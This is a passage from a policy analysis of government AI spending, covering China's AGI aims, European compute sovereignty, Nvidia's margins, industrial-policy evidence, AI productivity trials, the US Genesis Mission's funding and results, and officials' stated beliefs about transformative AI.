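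By contrast, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence. Chatham House takes a middle position, writing that China appears to have worked towards AGI since 2017 but that its policy priority seems to be spreading less advanced AI for everyday use.

Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. When the Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, it could have meant either. Spending does not show which one the government is pursuing, because the same data centre can train a frontier model or run software for a steelworks.

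On balance, the documents favour industrial use, though they do not rule out a serious AGI effort alongside it. This weakens the claim that the US must spend because China is already racing to build AGI, but it strengthens the commercial argument, since a China that is good at applying cheap AI would be a formidable exporter. CNAS considers Chinese companies more competitive in applications than in frontier models, partly because they can build on freely available Chinese models.

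### Computing at home with imported chips

European fears of dependence on American technology grew after events in 2025. Bego's Chatham House paper on the AI race describes how the Trump administration threatened in February to turn off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Later that year, after American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, its chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington might suddenly restrict Europe's access to critical technology.

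A data centre in Europe protects against only some of these dangers, and how well it does so depends heavily on who runs it. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it, so a Frankfurt site run by Amazon gives less protection than one run by a German company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70% of the European cloud storage market.

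A European operator would still need American chips, and Washington can restrict how buyers use them after the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop customers from getting round export controls by renting American chips in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the rule requires licences for five more countries. CNAS recommends going further and making access to American technology "contingent upon alignment with U.S. national security interests". An American strategist would see that condition as a sensible use of an advantage, but it is what worries the Europeans.

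A country can escape this dependence completely only if it controls every layer, which CNAS calls "exceptionally rare". *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School, goes further and argues that every national digital infrastructure needs traded components, many of which have few manufacturers. This is true even of the leaders, since American chip designers need TSMC, which in turn needs machines from the Dutch company ASML.

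The better argument for domestic computing is that it gives a country time to respond if foreign supply is cut off. A customer who loses a cloud account may lose access to all its computing the same day, whereas a country that can no longer import chips keeps the ones it has. Those chips would soon be outdated, since better ones come out every year or so, but they would still run software for hospitals and ministries while the country negotiated or found another supplier.

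Downloadable models strengthen this defence. A government can store a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and nobody can take it back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best such model about three months behind the best closed ones. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and some governments will not want to use it, but Europe also has open models from France's Mistral. So if foreign suppliers cut off a state that had its own computers and a stored model, it would fall behind but would still have AI. It doesn't have to finance a frontier model to get this protection.

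The risk of higher prices also varies by layer. At the model layer, CNAS finds that prices have held steady while quality has risen dramatically, because rivals soon match each new release. In chips, Nvidia faces less competition and has much more power over its customers, although other designers had about a third of the AI chip market by the end of 2025. A government worried about prices therefore has more reason to encourage rival chip designers than to fund a national model.

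Domestic capacity can improve a country's bargaining position even if it is little used, because a buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse a bad offer. Bego gives an example from satellites. Starlink is well ahead of its European competitor OneWeb, but Greenland and others have signed with OneWeb's owner or shown interest because they consider it politically safer. She calls the extra cost of such choices a "sovereignty premium". Some countries can also gain leverage by strengthening something that others need, as the Netherlands has with ASML, and this may be cheaper than copying what others already do well.

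The size of a reasonable premium depends on numbers that governments do not publish. Suppose a country spends €1 billion a year on spare capacity, and a cut-off would cost its economy €50 billion. The spending would break even at a 2% annual chance of a cut-off if the capacity prevented all of that damage, and at 4% if it prevented half. The United States may also retaliate against attempts at independence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has warned that it would view the exclusion of American companies from European tenders "negatively".

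### Who keeps the profits

A country can pay for AI infrastructure and see most of the profit go abroad. CNAS finds that makers of advanced chips have received the largest share of revenue from the AI boom so far. Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and kept 56% of it as net profit, about five times the average rate for large American companies. In a single quarter that it reported in November 2026, it kept about the same share, earning $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

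Europe's seven gigafactories need at least 700,000 chips. If they buy from Nvidia at $30,000 per chip, a figure chosen for illustration, the chips would cost about $21 billion, or about 60% of the whole plan's budget. At Nvidia's usual margin, nearly $12 billion of that would be profit, slightly more than the $11.4 billion public contribution. Some of the money would return to Europe through ASML, whose machines the chipmakers need, but probably not much.

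Developing models at home might not bring the profits back. CNAS judges that current frontier models probably lose money once research costs are counted, and that each has only a few months to earn money before a better model or a free one of similar quality appears. Investor documents project profits for Anthropic from 2028 and for OpenAI from 2030. A government that finances a national competitor today would be entering the part of the industry with very high costs and no proven way to recover them. Taxpayers could share in any success if the state took equity in the company, as American officials have proposed for AI firms.

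But profit is a poor measure of what a country gains from a technology that its whole economy uses. If innovators keep only a few per cent of the total benefit, as Nordhaus estimates, a hospital or factory that uses imported chips well may gain far more than Nvidia earns from selling them. These gains to users are the strongest economic argument for public computing, but the argument holds only if local firms use the machines. CNAS reports that data centre companies have sold their capacity years in advance and that American cloud companies buy most of the advanced chips. A start-up with six months of funding may not find enough computing power at a reasonable price.

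Canada's programme includes a fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing, and India's offers chips by the hour at subsidised rates. Neither programme makes its country independent of Nvidia, but both cost far less than a gigafactory, and the money reaches the firms that need it. The White House's Action Plan suggests an even cheaper option, a financial market where companies could buy computing for short periods, as traders buy oil. Such a market might make subsidies unnecessary for firms that can pay, though not for university researchers without revenue.

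Governments that outsource this work also risk strengthening the companies they want to depend on less. Sitaraman and Parek find that buying computing from established providers is the fastest way to offer it to the public, but that it can entrench those providers and leave the state with little expertise of its own. They see networks of universities and public institutes as better at training people and supporting research with no clear path to profit. Such networks would need very large, long-term funding to compete with private companies for talent.

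### What past industrial policy suggests

Economists have long doubted that governments can pick promising technologies, partly because of Japan's record. Richard Beason and David Weinstein found in 1996 that the Japanese government's postwar support had gone disproportionately to slow-growing industries and had not raised their productivity. Japan also invested early in AI through its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent more than $400 million over about ten years on special computers for logical reasoning. Ordinary computers soon overtook them, and AI later advanced through a different method, neural networks.

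Recent research is more favourable to industrial policy. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik point out that many older studies could not separate the effect of a subsidy from the government's reasons for granting it. If officials mainly help industries in trouble, the subsidised industries will do badly even when the subsidies work. Newer studies use sudden changes in policy to make fairer comparisons.

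Lane studied South Korea, which abruptly began promoting heavy industry and chemicals in 1973 and stopped after its president was assassinated in 1979. Lane found that the targeted industries grew faster than others, that companies buying their products also benefited, and that the gains outlasted the programme. This is the best precedent for governments that want to build an AI industry, but Korea was catching up in steel, ships and chemicals, which other countries had already shown how to make profitably, and nobody has yet shown how to do that with frontier models.

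China's support for shipbuilding is a reason for caution about funding AI to increase exports. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur studied the subsidies that began in 2006 and found that they greatly increased China's share of the world market but brought its shipbuilders only modest extra profit. They also found that much of the spending on attracting new companies was wasteful. The closures among China's AI companies suggest that something similar may be happening in AI.

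The form of support seems to matter as much as the choice of industry. Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung scored 18 American programmes from 1970 to 2020 and found that research and development had by far the best record, with DARPA as a model. Relying on a single firm to advance a technology gave inconsistent results. Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won research grants from the US Department of Energy with companies that narrowly lost. Small early grants roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, but larger, later grants had no measurable effect.

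This evidence favours spreading money across many firms and methods early on, and being able to stop funding them. General-purpose computing centres suit this approach fairly well because they do not commit a government to one model or company, although they do commit it to one generation of chips. A publicly financed national champion suits it badly. The best argument for funding one is strategic. A government may accept a poor return to ensure it has at least one domestic supplier, much as it does with fighter aircraft.

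The AI that governments help create also needs buyers. The Bennett School essay cites a finding that British innovation policy pays for computing and research without linking them to public bodies that would adopt the results. It recommends considering domestic capability when the state buys AI, and enforcing competition law so that new companies can enter the market. Britain has instead signalled that it will be more lenient toward the dominant technology companies, while counting on AI to help British ones grow.

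## Promised and measured returns in economic growth and science

If the users of AI gain much more from it than its makers do, the gains should eventually appear in national productivity, or output per hour worked. When Britain published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, ministers cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They valued this at an average of up to £47 billion a year over a decade. British productivity has grown by roughly half a per cent a year since the 2008 financial crisis, so the top of that forecast would quadruple the rate.

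In the same month, the government's *State of digital government review* put possible public-sector savings at £45 billion a year. Both figures describe a best case. The first assumes that the country fully adopts AI, and the second that it fully digitises public services. Much of the digitising, such as replacing paper forms and connecting databases, needs no AI.

American officials' most specific promises have been about science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

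### Trials of workers using AI

The best evidence that AI helps people work faster comes from studies of single jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared those who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices gained about 30% and the most experienced agents almost nothing, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of good agents to everyone else.

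Researchers have run larger experiments with programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture. Developers who received a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, although the plausible range for the increase is about 6% to 46%. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the assistant.

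METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR repeated its trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the data were also compatible with no effect. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many developers had begun withholding tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain may be larger. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and a trial that takes a year to run and publish will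 describe outdated tools.

The first METR trial also casts doubt on surveys that ask office workers how much time AI saves them. Skilled programmers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so these surveys should be treated as a measure of how much workers like the tool.

### Trials inside governments

Most of the government evidence comes from users' own estimates. In the last three months of 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. The trial had no comparison group.

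The Department for Business and Trade studied the same product more closely over the same months. It handed out 1,000 licences, asked users to keep diaries and watched some staff do set tasks. Copilot users were quicker at summarising documents and writing emails, but slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, though only a few people did the observed tasks.

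Even if the saving of 26 minutes is real, it does not by itself reduce government spending. If each person in a team of 100 saves 6% of their time, the total equals six full-time posts, but it is spread across all 100 people. The government saves money only if managers can rearrange the work so that the team needs fewer people. Otherwise the public benefits only if the team handles more cases or handles them better, and neither trial measured this.

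### From tasks to national output

Large productivity gains on particular tasks can have an almost undetectable effect on national economic growth. Suppose AI makes workers 20% more productive at tasks that account for 10% of a country's labour cost. Those tasks then take about 16.7% less time (1 − 1/1.2), which saves about 1.7% of total labour cost. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of production, goods and services become about 1% cheaper to produce. Spread over ten years, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

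In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimated that using AI would be profitable for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, at an average cost saving of about 14%. He multiplied the two to get a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other researchers' estimates into the same formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. They disagree with Acemoglu about how many tasks AI can do, how soon it will be worth using, and how much it saves.

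Neither estimate accounts for AI speeding up research itself, so a government that expects this will consider both far too low.

Limited use of AI is one reason the gains have come slowly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms use AI, but executives themselves use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. If AI doubled what an executive achieved in those 90 minutes, it would raise their output over a 40-hour week by less than 4%. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

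The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, with 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer jobs. About half of the expected gain therefore comes from employing fewer people, which may disappoint governments hoping for growth. Their employees expect AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

Bottlenecks also limit the total gain. If AI lets a planning office write its reports in a day instead of a week, but the committee that approves them still meets once a month, builders wait almost as long as before. People may also spend the time they save on things that statistics don't record. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the researchers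 found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

The benefits may also arrive late. Firms that adopt a new technology first have to retrain people and reorganise their work, and statisticians record that cost long before the benefit. American factories took decades to get the full value of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

### What national statistics show

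American productivity has grown faster recently, and some economists think AI is contributing. The quarterly figures are too volatile to show whether they are right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that nonfarm productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. By August 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-listings company, thought the trend had lasted long enough to suggest a structural shift. Its list of possible causes included early effects of AI, other gains in efficiency, and firms making better use of their existing workers.

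If AI were raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most, and there is some sign of this. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that since generative AI appeared, the information sector's productivity growth has far exceeded both its own usual rate and the rate for the economy as a whole. But that sector includes software companies, so some of its growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

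The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) compared industries across the economy from late 2023 to mid-2025. Industries with AI adoption ten percentage points higher had annual productivity growth about two percentage points faster. AI may have raised productivity, or industries that were already improving quickly may have been quicker to try AI. Adoption explained less than 3% of the differences between industries in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s.

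Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached the most sceptical conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, they judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI has, however, clearly raised the prices of components such as memory chips, as well as investment, since companies are building data centres at great speed.

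Most of that analysis dates from June 2026, before the strongest current models came out, so it is poor evidence about 2027. But it is good evidence that, until mid-2026, a government that justified its AI spending by national growth was relying on a forecast.

### The Genesis Mission's promises

America's main programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform, and to choose at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the mission would cut the time discoveries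 take "from years to days or even hours", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak. That project had a single goal that everyone would recognise when scientists reached it, and no private company was trying to do the same thing. It also had about $2 billion at 1940s prices, whereas Trump's order set no budget and made the effort depend on whatever money Congress provided.

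The central promise is hard to test because officials have described it in different ways. At launch, the aim was to double the "productivity and impact" of science. By July 2026, it was to double the country's research "output", according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Doubling output is a different goal, because a country can do it by doubling its spending, without raising productivity, which is how much it gets from the same money and people. The government has not announced which measure it will use. A count of scientific papers would be a bad choice, since AI makes papers quicker to write whether or not they contain a discovery.

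On a strict reading, the target of doubling research productivity in ten years is extremely ambitious, because it requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as economic growth per researcher and found that it had been falling by about 5% a year in the United States. AI would have to offset that decline before it could raise productivity.

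Other promises are easier to check. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, told Axios in *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that he wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

### The mission's money

In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for AI in science, drawn from the 2025 tax law and existing appropriations (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*). In March 2026, it invited research teams to compete for another $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026).

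On 22 July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies, and the Energy Department named the 278 projects that had won its competition. Some news reports treated the two announcements as one. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes the $5 billion as funding the 278 projects, which it says the department chose from more than 5,000 applications. But FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that those projects share about $250 million of the $293 million, an average of $0.9 million each.

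Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The department also noted that selecting a project did not yet commit it to funding the work. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to halve nuclear reactors' development times and operating costs.

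The $5 billion is a looser figure because it includes research awards and funding opportunities along with datasets and the use of facilities, many of which the government already had. It also may not be extra money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

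Companies had also promised more than $800 million by July (Department of Energy, 2026). By October the total was $2.4 billion from 11 partners, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). These contributions are AI tools and credits for computing time, not cash. If the companies value them at the prices they charge customers, the gifts cost them much less than $2.4 billion. The gifts also introduce thousands of scientists to the donors' products. The White House nevertheless included the $2.4 billion in a package of science initiatives worth over $6 billion (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*).

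The administration promoted Genesis while asking Congress to cut funding for much of the science that Genesis is meant to speed up. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) lists proposed cuts for fiscal 2027 of 54.7% at NSF, 46.3% in NASA's science programmes, 15% at the Energy Department's Office of Science and 12.8% at the National Institutes of Health. NSF's budget is nearly $9 billion, so its cut alone would be close to $5 billion in a single year, about as much as all federal commitments to Genesis.

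The cuts would come at once, while any gains in productivity would come over ten years. Doubling productivity would let a country get more science for less money, but that doubling has not happened. Critics quoted in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) find the goals and the cuts hard to reconcile. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. He may be right about his own office even if NSF and NASA are using money they would otherwise have spent on other research.

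Congress has shown little enthusiasm for either half of the plan. It rejected similar cuts the year before, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November offered up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. "We are limited by funding", Gil said.

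### What the mission has produced

Trump gave the Energy Department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. A month before the deadline, the department demonstrated it to a full room in Washington, though some of the audience were disappointed that the demonstration was a recording. The video showed researchers choosing an AI model and starting work without waiting for a purchase to go through. They can also use simulation tools and data from the national laboratories with a single login. The demonstration showed a useful way of doing research but did not yet include a scientific finding.

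At the mission's first anniversary, officials could point to the platform, the awards and a consortium of about 70 partner organisations, but not to a discovery the mission had made possible. The teams had won their awards only four months earlier, so it would be unreasonable to expect one yet. Trump also ordered a yearly report to the president on "measurable scientific advances", with the first due on 24 November 2026, but he did not require the department to publish it.

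### Proofs and experiments

The year's most impressive AI results in research came from mathematics, and Genesis contributed nothing to most of them. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of scientific computing and in AI itself. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026), the work needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 2.25, and no method can do better. Over decades, researchers had reduced the power from 3 to about 2.37, and many had expected the final answer to be 2.

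*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), a mathematics blog post, describes a five-page paper by Anthropic's model Claude that settles the problem, which Anthropic posted on 2 December. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself, and Claude's counterexample proves that it need not. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones on certain problems. The company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day.

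These returns have been demonstrated. Computer proof checkers have verified key parts of the work, and people had tried and failed for decades. That does not establish their economic value. Earlier record-breaking methods for multiplying matrices were faster only for matrices too large for any real computer, so a better exponent may not make software run faster.

Mathematics is also the science in which AI is least likely to be held up by physical testing. A computer can check a proof, whereas a new alloy has to be made in a furnace and a new drug has to be tested in patients. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports signs of such delays in a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.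 The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

The survey came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, so two of the three organisations behind it belong to a company that sells AI, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. If the seven hours are accurate and come out of a 40-hour week, a scientist who did the old week's work in 33 hours and used the rest equally well would get about 21% more done. That would be a very good return on a software subscription, but it is far from doubling, and the growing backlogs suggest that many scientists cannot use the extra time equally well.

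Stronger claims about AI in the laboratory warrant caution. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) became famous for reporting that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. MIT, where the paper was written, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### What public money added

Governments paid for little of what researchers have measured so far. Companies built the assistants in the workplace trials, and employers bought them because they expected to benefit. The leading proofs whose origins this section describes came from OpenAI, Anthropic and a start-up using Anthropic's model. Public money contributed to them indirectly, since universities and research councils supported many of the mathematicians whose work the models learned from.

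The case for public funding is stronger where it provides something companies need but cannot easily build themselves. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was developed by Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, and the work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The system learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists, many of them on public grants, had worked out over half a century and shared freely. DeepMind could hardly have built AlphaFold without that data.

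Some of Genesis fits this pattern. Gil says that preparing the government's datasets for AI still takes a "huge amount of effort", and few companies would do this for data they do not own. The agencies also plan automated laboratories where robots run experiments around the clock. If untested hypotheses are piling up, these laboratories are the right place to spend. Paying for access to commercial models adds much less, particularly when the companies are offering it for free.

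Scientific American reports that the administration's proposed budget seeks more applied AI research at the defence and energy departments but would cut NSF's basic AI research by 32%. Fitzpatrick and Borges of CSIS argue that companies are good at research aimed at commercial use but rarely fund work driven by curiosity alone. If they are right, the budget would cut the kind of research that private money is least likely to replace.

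The Energy Department is unusually well placed to measure what Genesis adds, because it received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 winners. It could repeat Howell's comparison of applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost, with independent reviewers judging what each group discovers over the next five years. Most of the losing teams will be using commercial AI anyway, so the comparison would measure what the government's money achieves beyond what scientists can already buy.

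## Belief in transformative AI as a reason to spend

A government that expects AI to transform the economy or the balance of power within a few years will judge its spending by what it expects AI to do, and will find small gains so far a weak objection. Some American officials have argued this way openly. Many more have only called AI important, which is a weaker claim, since ministers also think ports and antibiotics are important without expecting either to transform the world.

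A statement is good evidence of the stronger belief if the speaker predicts that AI will match people across most mental work or bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and gives that prediction as a reason to act now. Few official texts contain such a statement.

### Officials who gave AGI as their reason

The clearest case is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. They wanted the executive branch to have funding and multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American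 defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The commissioners did not specify a sum or a date in their recommendation. They also set two different thresholds for success, saying that AGI would be as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match most people at everything and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematician, so Congress could not have known when the project had reached its goal.

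Two commissioners explained their thinking to Axios (2025) three months later. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. When the interviewer raised the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, which leaves open whether anyone could control it.

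Some advocates of the spending had ties to companies that might benefit from it. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, was also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive. OpenAI had called for more government funding of AI a week before the commission did, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The commissioners may have been sincere, but the contracts they proposed would have gone to an industry that was already seeking government funding.

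In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Ben Buchanan, President Biden's top adviser on AI, described similar expectations inside the White House. Buchanan disliked the term AGI and doubted that AI would do almost every human cognitive task within about four years. But because of trends he had watched while in office, he expected "something like that", quite likely during Trump's term. He called continued American leadership "fundamental" to national security. His main examples of what China might gain were better hacking and faster intelligence analysis, both extensions of what AI already does.

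Buchanan had left government, so he had a record to defend but no budget. His record suggests that belief in transformative AI does not always lead to large spending. He emphasised export controls on chips and a safety institute, both of which cost far less than a Manhattan Project.

### "Super intelligence" and other statements of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasts the president's label with what researchers originally meant by the phrase, a hypothetical AI far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott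 Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The term "super intelligence" is poor evidence of belief in transformative AI, even though it sounds like the strongest possible statement of that belief. It covers everything the older term "AI" covered, including spam filters. An official who now asks for money for "super intelligence" may therefore want a machine that outthinks humanity or a better chatbot for the benefits office.

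Other texts of 2026 call AI important without predicting that it will be transformative. According to the White House, Trump's June memorandum on national security requires a yearly review of key guidance and forbids suppliers to disable or alter, without prior approval, an AI system that troops depend on. Both rules make sense for any fast-changing technology. The White House said Trump signed that month's cybersecurity order to keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation". Kratsios told Congress in July that American "technological dominance cannot be taken for granted", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He was defending the Genesis Mission, which borrowed the comparison with the Manhattan Project but aims at scientific discoveries, not AGI.

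A few politicians have implied that AI could be transformative without using the word. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks worried in June about China pulling even slightly ahead. In most industries, a rival's slight lead is a nuisance. Their fear makes most sense if a slight lead in AI can grow into a large one, and the CIA director's comparison of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons" supports this reading.

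The commission has moved on to other subjects. In 2025 it asked for a national quantum programme, although it still expected whoever led in quantum technology and AI to gain "asymmetric" advantages, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI from chips to models, but none on AGI. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the commission's AI proposals: security reviews for Chinese open models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that exporters prove that selling advanced chips to China would not use up capacity America needs. Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI project to Axios, now lead the commission as vice chair and chair. They may still want the project, but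 it no longer dominates their advice.

### Four premises and a formula

The reasoning behind an AGI programme needs four premises, which officials rarely set out together:

1. Transformative AI may come soon.
2. The first state to have it gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Public money changes who is first, or how well prepared the state is.
4. Waiting costs more than an investment that turns out to be wasted.

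The premises combine into a simple formula. Let C be the cost of a programme, p the chance that transformative AI comes in time to matter, a the chance that the programme then changes the outcome, and V the value of that change. The expected gain is p × a × V, and the programme is worth its cost if this exceeds C.

Suppose C is $46 billion, the size of a recent American budget request, and V is $5 trillion, about a sixth of annual American economic output. If the programme were certain to change the outcome (a = 1), p would have to exceed 46/5,000, or 0.92%. That threshold would rise to 9.2% if the programme had one chance in ten of changing the outcome (a = 0.1), and to 92% if it had one chance in a hundred (a = 0.01). A tenfold error in a therefore matters as much as a tenfold error in p, but the public argument is mostly about p.

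The formula leaves out the programme's ordinary benefits, which lower the threshold, and its possible harms, which raise it. Computing centres have ordinary uses, so a programme is rarely a total loss. If scientists and hospitals got $20 billion of value from the chips and buildings, the net cost would be $26 billion, and the threshold at a = 0.1 would fall from 9.2% to 5.2%. But suppose that, if transformative AI is coming, a hurried race adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected harm is then $500 billion, which cancels a × V, and no value of p would make the programme worth its cost.

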